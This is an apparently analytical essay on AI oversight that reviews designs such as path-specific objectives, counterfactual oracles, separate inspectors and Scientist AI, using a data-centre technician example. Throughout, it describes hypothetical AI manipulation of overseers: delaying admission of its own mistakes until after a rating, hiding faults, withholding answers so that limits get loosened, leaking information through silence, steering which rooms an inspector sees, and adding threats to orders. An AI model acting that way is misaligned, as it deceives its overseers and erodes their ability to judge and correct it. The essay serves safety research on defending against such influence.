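The writer Gwern objected that harmful answers aren't rare. In his example, an AI plans a cancer research project that needs a database, and either of two common products would work. One has a default password that users often forget to change. The AI picks that one, an outsider gets in, and soon thousands of people have copies of the AI. Nothing in the plan looks suspicious, because the AI has made only one choice between two reasonable options.

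Another commenter replied that this AI has far more than one bit of influence, because it also decides which choice matters. If Fischer's method leaves two acceptable plans, the AI can pick either one but can't also change the database. Fischer agreed, and added that measuring optimization in bits is "a lot more subtle than it appears at first sight".

Suppose a share q of acceptable plans would serve the AI's own goals, and the AI can choose among N acceptable plans drawn at random. The chance that at least one of them would serve those goals is 1 − (1 − q)^N, which is at most N × q. Since k bits can select among 2^k plans, k bits of choice can multiply the danger by at most 2^k, the same limit as for beliefs.

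| Share of acceptable plans that are harmful | Chance with no choice (1 plan) | With 1 bit (2 plans) | With 5 bits (32 plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.002% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 2% | 28% |
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 75% | Almost 100% |

Fischer's argument concerns the top row, and Gwern's the bottom one. Gwern argued that when failure is already likely, even a little malicious choice can add a lot to its probability. Bits measure how much a choice can multiply a danger, so a designer also has to know how common the danger was to begin with. It may be very common for orders that affect an overseer's opinion. For example, when the AI could send "Restore the setting" on Friday or Monday, one of its two acceptable options already helped its rating.

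If the AI gives no answer under Fischer's method, its users may assume that the restriction is too tight and loosen it. An AI could therefore withhold answers until they had loosened it enough. Any low-bandwidth channel might share this weakness. For example, managers whose AI often replied "No suitable order" would probably assume that the list of orders was too short and add more.

An AI can also convey information by not answering. One reader calculated that this choice gives the AI one bit per question, and wondered whether it could conquer the world in "one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less". Fischer thought the total could well be larger if the AI tricked people into asking many questions. At 500 bits a year, the technician's AI would need 16 years to send a kilobyte. An AI directing 4,000 technicians would send a kilobyte every day, though no single person would read all of it.

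### Limiting what the AI can see

A designer can also restrict the facts the AI bases its messages on. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, analyse this for a medical treatment that helps some patients and harms the rest. The designer doesn't know whether the AI's goal is to help or to harm. He chooses which patient attributes the AI receives, and the AI reports how they relate to the need for treatment. He can check its report only against what he already knows, such as how many patients need treatment overall.

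Suppose 40% of patients need the treatment. Each correct treatment scores 1 and each mistaken one scores −1, so without the AI the designer would treat nobody and score 0. He now shows the AI an attribute that 40% of patients have. At best, these are exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI says so, and he scores 0.4 per patient. At worst, the same patients need treatment, but the AI claims that none of them do and that two thirds of the others do. This claim also implies that 40% of all patients need treatment (0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4), so he can't detect the lie. He treats the other 60%, none of whom need it, and scores −0.6 per patient.

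Now suppose that 25% of patients need treatment and the attribute picks out just 1% of all patients. The AI can't persuade him to treat the other 99%, because he knows that at most about a quarter of them could need it. It can mislead him only about the 1%, so his score lies between −0.01 and 0.01. The attribute sorts patients into two groups in both examples, so a designer who only counted the AI's options would miss that the worst-case scores differ by a factor of sixty.

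He gives up nearly all the benefit of a helpful AI in exchange for this safety. Fudenberg and Liang find that a designer should show the AI everything useful if he trusts it enough, and nothing if he is worried enough. In between, he should reveal attributes that identify small groups with a high need for treatment. The trade-off is worse when about half the patients need treatment, because he is then close to his threshold and the AI could get him to treat either the 1% or the 99%.

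*Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (2024) describes a result by Ichihashi on the same kind of restriction, in which the receiver can limit what the sender learns before they communicate. In his setting, the receiver can do as well as she would if she were persuading the sender instead.

Hiding the date from the technician's AI would restrict it without making it much less useful, since a broken pump needs replacing on any day of the week. The AI could still send all four orders, but delaying "Restore the setting" until after Friday's rating would be harder, though it might work out the day from how busy the servers were. Hiding the record of its own settings would do more to stop it from protecting its reputation, but then it couldn't tell the technician when a setting was wrong.

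## Separate overseers and removed incentives

Hiding the date from the technician's AI, shortening its orders and putting them in code are attempts to reduce what she can learn from an order. A designer could instead accept that orders will change her beliefs and try to make the change harmless. One way is to have someone who never receives orders do the Friday rating. Another is to let the technician keep doing the rating, but train the AI so that it gains nothing by choosing an order for its effect on her opinion.

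### An inspector who never receives orders

Suppose an inspector now rates the AI every Friday, and the technician only does repairs. The inspector never reads "the setting that the night shift changed", so the phrase can't lead her to blame the night shift. She also doesn't spend a month defending a new procedure to colleagues, or get used to confirming 50 orders a day. Separating the roles blocks these direct effects on the person who checks the AI, while still letting the AI tell the technician whatever the technician needs to know.

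It also limits what the inspector can learn second-hand. The technician learned an average of 0.811 bits per fault from the orders about whether the AI was to blame, and an inspector who hears about the orders only from the technician can't learn more than that from them on average. If the technician mentions a random 30% of the orders, the inspector gets 0.3 × 0.811 = 0.243 bits. But people don't choose their anecdotes at random. If the technician mentions only the orders that undo the AI's mistakes, an inspector who knows this habit gets all 0.811 bits, because she can infer from silence after a fault that the AI wasn't to blame.

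Retelling can also hide where an opinion came from. If the AI's wording has convinced the technician that a new procedure is better, she will recommend it in her own words. An inspector who would have discounted the claim from the AI may accept it from a colleague with twenty years' experience.

The AI can also influence the inspector without anyone talking to her, because its orders affect what she sees. Suppose ten rooms have overheated, the technician can repair four before Friday, and the inspector always visits the two nearest the lift. If the AI picks the four rooms at random, the chance that she finds both her rooms repaired is 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13%. If it sends the technician to those two rooms first, the chance is 100%. The technician does four repairs either way, and every order is truthful. The inspector could prevent this by choosing her two rooms at random on Friday morning.

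If a stricter designer forbade the two women to talk about the AI, the inspector could not hear about it from the technician, who opens the pump and finds nothing wrong with it. The inspector would have to rely on the AI's own reports or on a thermometer.

The inspector's distance from the orders is still useful if she can talk to the technician. Someone who sees a friend's views become more extreme after reading a website is unlikely to adopt those views without reading it herself. Similarly, the inspector could ask the technician how accurate the AI is, compare the answer with the repair records, and notice that the technician trusts it too much, without reading the messages that built up that trust.

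Separation makes it harder for an AI to influence the inspector, but an AI trained on the inspector's ratings still has an incentive to try, through the technician or the choice of rooms.

### Leaving one path out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way to remove that reason. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily do harm there. Their example is a person's political beliefs. An overseer's opinion of the AI seems to qualify too, since nobody can specify in advance exactly how much she should trust it. They train the AI so that changing such beliefs is never a means to a reward, rather than trying to reward it for giving people the right beliefs.

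The method starts with a diagram in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. If the technician still does the rating, two paths lead from the AI's order to its reward:

- order → repair → cool room → reward
- order → belief about the AI → Friday rating → reward

An AI has an instrumental control incentive over something if controlling it is a way to get reward. By the test in *Agent Incentives* (2021), a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path runs from the AI's decision, through that thing, to the reward. Here the technician's belief and the repair both lie on such a path.

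A path-specific objective counts the effects an order has through the repair but not those it has through her belief. During training, the designer calculates the reward as if she believed what she would have believed after some default action, whatever order the AI sends.

In this example, the AI can send "Restore the setting" on Friday or delay it until Monday. A repair on Friday is worth 10 points and one on Monday is worth 8, because the room stays hot over the weekend. The technician's rating adds 1 point if she has just learned of the AI's mistake and 5 if she hasn't. For simplicity, only this Friday's rating counts.

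| Day of the order | Points for the repair | Her actual rating | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Monday | 8 | 5 | 13 | 8 + 5 = 13 |

The ordinary reward favours waiting. The path-specific reward favours sending the order at once, because it uses the rating she would have given if no order had come on Friday, which is 5 in both rows. With a default that led to a rating of 1, the path-specific rewards would be 11 and 9, and the AI would still send the order at once.

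The technician still reads Friday's order, learns that the AI was at fault and gives it 1 point. The order affects her opinion, but the AI did not choose it for that effect. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish removing an AI's incentive to influence a delicate state, such as her opinion, from training the AI to keep that state constant or to avoid influencing it. An AI trained to keep her opinion constant would have a reason to hide its mistake.

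Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, had already tried to formalise a similar goal, crediting Chris Olah with the idea. In one example, an AI maximises its reward but ignores any effect through the program that calculates the reward, so it has no incentive to rewrite that program. Sahbane (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, applies path-specific objectives to deception in two simple games. The paper also analyses shielding, which monitors an AI for unsafe policies and replaces them with a safe one. A shield has to recognise deception, which is unnecessary if a path-specific objective excludes the path through which the AI would benefit from deceiving.

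### An ice cream and a news feed

Farquhar and colleagues first tested their method on an agent trying to reach an ice cream. The long way round is worth 1 point, because the ice cream melts before the agent arrives. The short way is worth 10, but a person blocks it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

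They then made the agent act at random 10% of the time. It sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then deliberately took the short way, which was now open. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. It is less desirable in oversight, because an AI that accidentally gained an overseer's undeserved trust could exploit that trust in the same way.

Their other test simulated a service recommending articles to users who became more interested in whatever topics they saw. Treating the users' preferences as delicate slowed the change in them without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed the preferences somewhat.

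The method also requires a causal diagram, some way of observing beliefs, and an estimate of how those beliefs would have developed after the default action. Experiments alone can't supply that estimate beyond a single step, so designers need a simulation or extra assumptions. The simplest approximation is to freeze the beliefs at their starting value, for example by using the technician's opinion of the AI on Monday morning in every calculation that week.

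### When one belief serves two purposes

The two-path diagram assumes that the technician's beliefs about the AI affect only her rating. A common-sense objection is that beliefs are too closely connected for a designer to protect some and leave the rest free. For example, if she understands the fault, she can repair it better, but she also knows whom to blame for it.

Suppose the AI typed a Fahrenheit temperature into a cooling unit that uses Celsius. It can send the technician only "Check the settings", which doesn't reveal whose mistake it was, or add an explanation that does. She fixes the problem 90% of the time with the explanation and 60% of the time without it. A successful repair is worth 10 points, so the average is 9 points with the explanation and 6 without it. She gives a rating of 1 if she reads the explanation and 5 if she doesn't.

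| How training calculates the reward | With the explanation | Without it | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 | Hide the mistake |
| All her beliefs about the fault stay at the default | 6 + 5 = 11 | 6 + 5 = 11 | No difference |
| Only her opinion of the AI stays at the default, and the AI thinks her rating depends on that opinion | 9 + 5 = 14 | 6 + 5 = 11 | Explain |
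| The same, but the AI thinks her rating depends on her understanding | 9 + 1 = 10 | 6 + 5 = 11 | Hide the mistake |

If the designer freezes all the technician's beliefs about the fault, the AI has no reason to explain anything, because the calculation assumes she won't learn from an explanation. The designer wants the third row, where the technician understands the fault but her opinion of the AI stays as it was. But if every technician who understands this fault also thinks less of the AI, the training data contain no examples of that combination. The AI has to guess how she would rate it, and the guesses in the last two rows fit the data equally well.

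In *Counterfactual control incentives*, Armstrong and Gorman describe this problem in a mobile game whose AI chooses opponents for new players. A newcomer who loses to a better player with an expensive weapon may blame the weapon for her loss and buy one. To remove the AI's incentive to exploit this, a designer has it predict purchases as if the newcomer still ranked the weapons as she did before the match. This works if she is choosing between two swords that differ only in looks and price.

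But if the expensive weapon is a mace, watching it in use also teaches her how to fight with one. The AI never meets a player who has learned to use the mace without also ranking it higher. It might predict that a player with the skill but not the higher ranking would buy the cheaper sword because of her ranking, or the mace because of her skill. If it predicts the mace, it will keep promoting the mace despite the safeguard.

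More data may not solve the problem, because the few people who have one belief without the other may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The AI would then base its treatment of every player on the artist's taste. The equivalent at the data centre is a technician who knows that the AI caused the fault and thinks no worse of it. She is unusually forgiving, so her ratings would be a poor guide to anyone else's.

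The safeguard can still help when the effects are easier to separate. A commenter on their post imagines a site that suggests five posts, one at a time, to users who leave as soon as they decline one. Users have a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post. They have only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but anyone who does develops a taste for pandas and clicks on the other four. Panda posts therefore average 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks per user, compared with 0.97 for cat posts. An AI that ignores changes in taste calculates with a 40% chance for every panda post, which gives an average of only 0.66 clicks, so it shows cat posts.

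A designer can avoid splitting the technician's beliefs by cutting the path later, at the rating. If training assumes a rating of 5 whatever she believes, the explanation is worth 9 + 5 = 14 and silence is worth 6 + 5 = 11, so the AI explains. This amounts to leaving the rating out of the reward, which works here because a thermometer can show whether the repair succeeded. If the AI's job is to suggest how to greet customers, people's approval may be the only measure of success, and removing it would leave little to train on. The objection that beliefs can't be split is therefore most serious for work that only human judgment can assess.

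Leaving out the rating doesn't remove every reason to influence her. A technician who trusts the AI will carry out more of its orders, so an AI rewarded only for cool rooms still benefits from her trust. The designer could also hold her trust at a default level in the calculation, but some of her beliefs must be able to change, because if the designer assumed that she never noticed an order, no order could lead to a repair.

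### An oracle that earns nothing from its readers

Armstrong and O'Rourke, who proposed the low-bandwidth oracle, also designed a counterfactual oracle, which gets no reward for any answer that people read. After it answers, a random event called an erasure has a small chance of hiding the answer. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read its answer. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer, and an automatic system later scores it against the actual outcome.

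One suitable score is −(F − o)², where F is the true value and o is the oracle's answer. Its average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. As long as nobody can tamper with the scoring, the oracle does best by accurately predicting what will happen if nobody reads its answer. Manipulating readers doesn't raise its score, so its answers don't need a length limit.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If an erasure hid the prediction, company number i earned 26 − i. If the prediction became public, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. For example, a company that would have earned 6 with the prediction hidden earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a public prediction of 6.

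The network learned only from erased episodes, and its error in those fell to zero. Its error in public episodes did not, because it kept predicting what would have happened if no one had seen its prediction. The correct public prediction for the same company would have been 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

An order is an extreme case because it does nothing unless someone receives it. If an erasure hides "Replace the pump", nobody replaces the pump and the room stays hot, as it would if the hidden order were a bad one. Both orders get the same score, so a counterfactual oracle can't learn to give orders from their results.

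The oracle can still learn to answer the question behind an order, such as "Which part failed?" After an answer is erased, an engineer who hasn't seen it can take the unit apart and record the cause. A pump's condition doesn't depend on whether anyone reads a diagnosis, so the oracle's diagnoses should be just as accurate when the technician reads them. She then decides for herself to replace the pump. If the AI's own wrong setting caused the failure, the oracle has nothing to gain by hiding it, even though the truth may lower her opinion of the AI.

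The question "Which repair will work?" is harder, because someone has to try a repair in the erased cases too. Armstrong and O'Rourke make the same point about asking whether a medical treatment will work. The data centre could send the technician a random repair order after each erasure and score the oracle's prediction for that repair. With four equally likely causes, three quarters of these repairs would be wrong. If erasures followed 1% of faults, about one repair would be wasted for every 130 faults, which seems tolerable.

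Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that an answer that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong world once someone has. This is harmless when the question is about a pump, but it matters for a question like "Will the night shift cope on Sunday?", because the answer may affect how hard the shift prepares.

Heitzig would rather have the oracle predict what will happen after people read its answer. But more than one answer may come true if announced. In one example, investors react to the forecast of a startup's chance of success, so either 10% or 90% would be correct if the oracle announced it. By choosing between these figures, the oracle would affect how likely the startup is to succeed.

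Heitzig therefore proposes to "take away the choice rather than the influence". The oracle would report a set of values determined by a fixed rule. For simple questions, under a mild assumption about how people react, this set is the range between the outcome if people are told nothing and the prediction that comes true once people know it. For the company that would earn 6 if told nothing, the same approach gives a range from 6 to 10.5.

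This works better for forecasts than for orders, because a technician can't act on a range of repairs. Whoever picks one repair for her makes the kind of choice Heitzig wanted to take away from the oracle.

### A new AI for every round of feedback

Another option is to use people's feedback only to train a new AI. After a week of orders, the technician's rating would help train next week's AI but would not be used to train the one that sent the orders. Anthropic has trained a new model in each round of human feedback, although it did so to get better data rather than to protect anyone's beliefs.

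The method does not restrict what the AI tells people, so it works well for useful orders. The new AI can learn from orders that worked only because the technician understood them and cooperated.

This design removes the incentive to change how the technician judges, for example by making her easier to please next week. But it isn't influence-blind, because training still favours orders that please her as she is. A new AI trained on her ratings could learn to delay bad news until Monday, even though it has never sent her an order and won't benefit from her next rating.

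The method also slows feedback, because each AI has to finish at least one job before anyone's judgment can affect training. And the technician is the same person throughout, so any habit of relying on one AI may carry over to the next.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a related idea from David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, in which recommendation systems keep swapping users so that each system benefits less from having changed its users. Users' preferences changed less at first, because the swapping slowed the systems' learning. Later, the swapping made the recommendations more accurate, and preferences changed more.

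### Predicting a reaction without being trained to cause it

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design called Scientist AI. Its central component is a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true, based on a fixed set of data. The data distinguish facts from claims, so a sentence from a blog appears as "someone claimed this" rather than as a fact.

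The predictor's training must be consequence-invariant, meaning that it never rewards, ranks or selects a predictor because of the effects its answers have on the world. The predictor can still learn to forecast those effects. It might estimate that a technician will give a low rating after "Restore the setting", but training would never favour one version of the predictor because technicians had rated it highly. Events after its release can be used only as ordinary records in a later dataset, to train a later predictor.

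Under the formal definition, consequence-invariant training must treat predictors the same way if the labels are swapped between futures that were equally likely beforehand, such as two results of a coin toss. Training that favoured a predictor for making one of those futures happen would fail this test, because the swap would change which predictor it favoured. The test can't detect a preference about something the past has already settled, and Bengio and colleagues say the requirement is difficult to certify from a system's outward behaviour.

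A predictor doesn't give orders, so a separate program, called a scaffold, has to turn its predictions into actions. For each of the four repair orders, the scaffold could get the predicted probability that the room will cool within an hour if the technician receives that order. It could then send the order with the highest probability. The predictions can account for her reading, understanding and acting on the order, and the design doesn't need erasures or random repairs. Of the designs considered here, this one seems best suited to orders that depend on a person's response.

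But the scaffold chooses orders for their consequences. Suppose it can also choose the wording, and the predictor estimates an 80% chance of a cool room after "Replace the pump" and a 90% chance if the order adds that the last person who delayed a repair lost her job. A scaffold that picks the order with the higher estimate will send the threat because of its effect on the recipient's beliefs, even though the predictor was honest.

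Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a system built around their predictor can pursue goals even if the predictor doesn't, and they leave the safety of such systems outside the paper's scope. But they require the scaffold's criteria to be explicit and open to audit, so a reviewer could find the rule that led to the threat and replace it with one that chooses only the repair and leaves the wording to a fixed template. The same tendency would be much harder to find inside a neural network trained on ratings.

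Bengio and colleagues' main theorem puts an upper limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors found at any level of training error, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. To use invented figures, if the share were one in a billion and training could increase it a thousandfold, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that the share is small but do not measure it.

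The argument that dangerous predictors are rare also concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. A single choice between two ordinary phrasings can improve an overseer's opinion, and half of all predictors might make that choice by chance. The theorem therefore offers little protection against small biases in an overseer's judgment.

### Influence that nobody aimed at

None of these designs stops the technician from changing her mind. Whether that is safe depends on how well her judgment withstands influence that was not chosen for its effect on her. Farquhar and colleagues call something stable if actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while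 influences pull them in many directions.

Influences in many directions tend to cancel out. Suppose each order raises or lowers the technician's trust in the AI by one unit at random. After 250 orders, her trust will typically be about √250, or 16, units from where it started. If every order raised her trust, it would rise by 250 units.

Unaimed influence can still push her trust in one direction, though. If 60% of the orders raise her trust because most of the AI's repairs work, and the other 40% lower it, her trust rises by an average of 250 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 50 units. Some of that rise is justified, because she should trust an AI more after seeing it succeed. The rest may come from habit, or from confident phrasing that the AI picked up from human writing. If the same AI directs thousands of technicians, most of them may drift in the same direction, so asking several of them won't necessarily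 correct the error.

Farquhar and colleagues give a more worrying example, in which the articles a user finds most interesting are also the ones that would radicalise him. A system that only tried to interest him would radicalise him as a side effect. Something similar could happen in oversight if the explanations that help technicians most also make the AI seem more reliable than it is.

A single example can show that a belief is unstable, but stability is hard to prove. Farquhar and colleagues describe stability as empirical and a matter of degree. The small effect in the tuition-fee experiment is mildly reassuring, but those students wrote for only a few minutes, and a technician may follow an AI's orders for years.

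An AI with no stake in the technician's opinion of it also has no reason to correct that opinion. If she overestimates how well it diagnoses faulty sensors, a path-specific objective gives it no incentive to warn her unless her mistake leads to a failed repair. A separate inspector could catch the mistake instead by asking her every month how often she expects the AI to be right about each kind of fault. If she said 95% for sensors and the records showed 80%, her employer could show her the records and have her diagnose more sensor faults on her own, even if the AI had never tried to win her trust.
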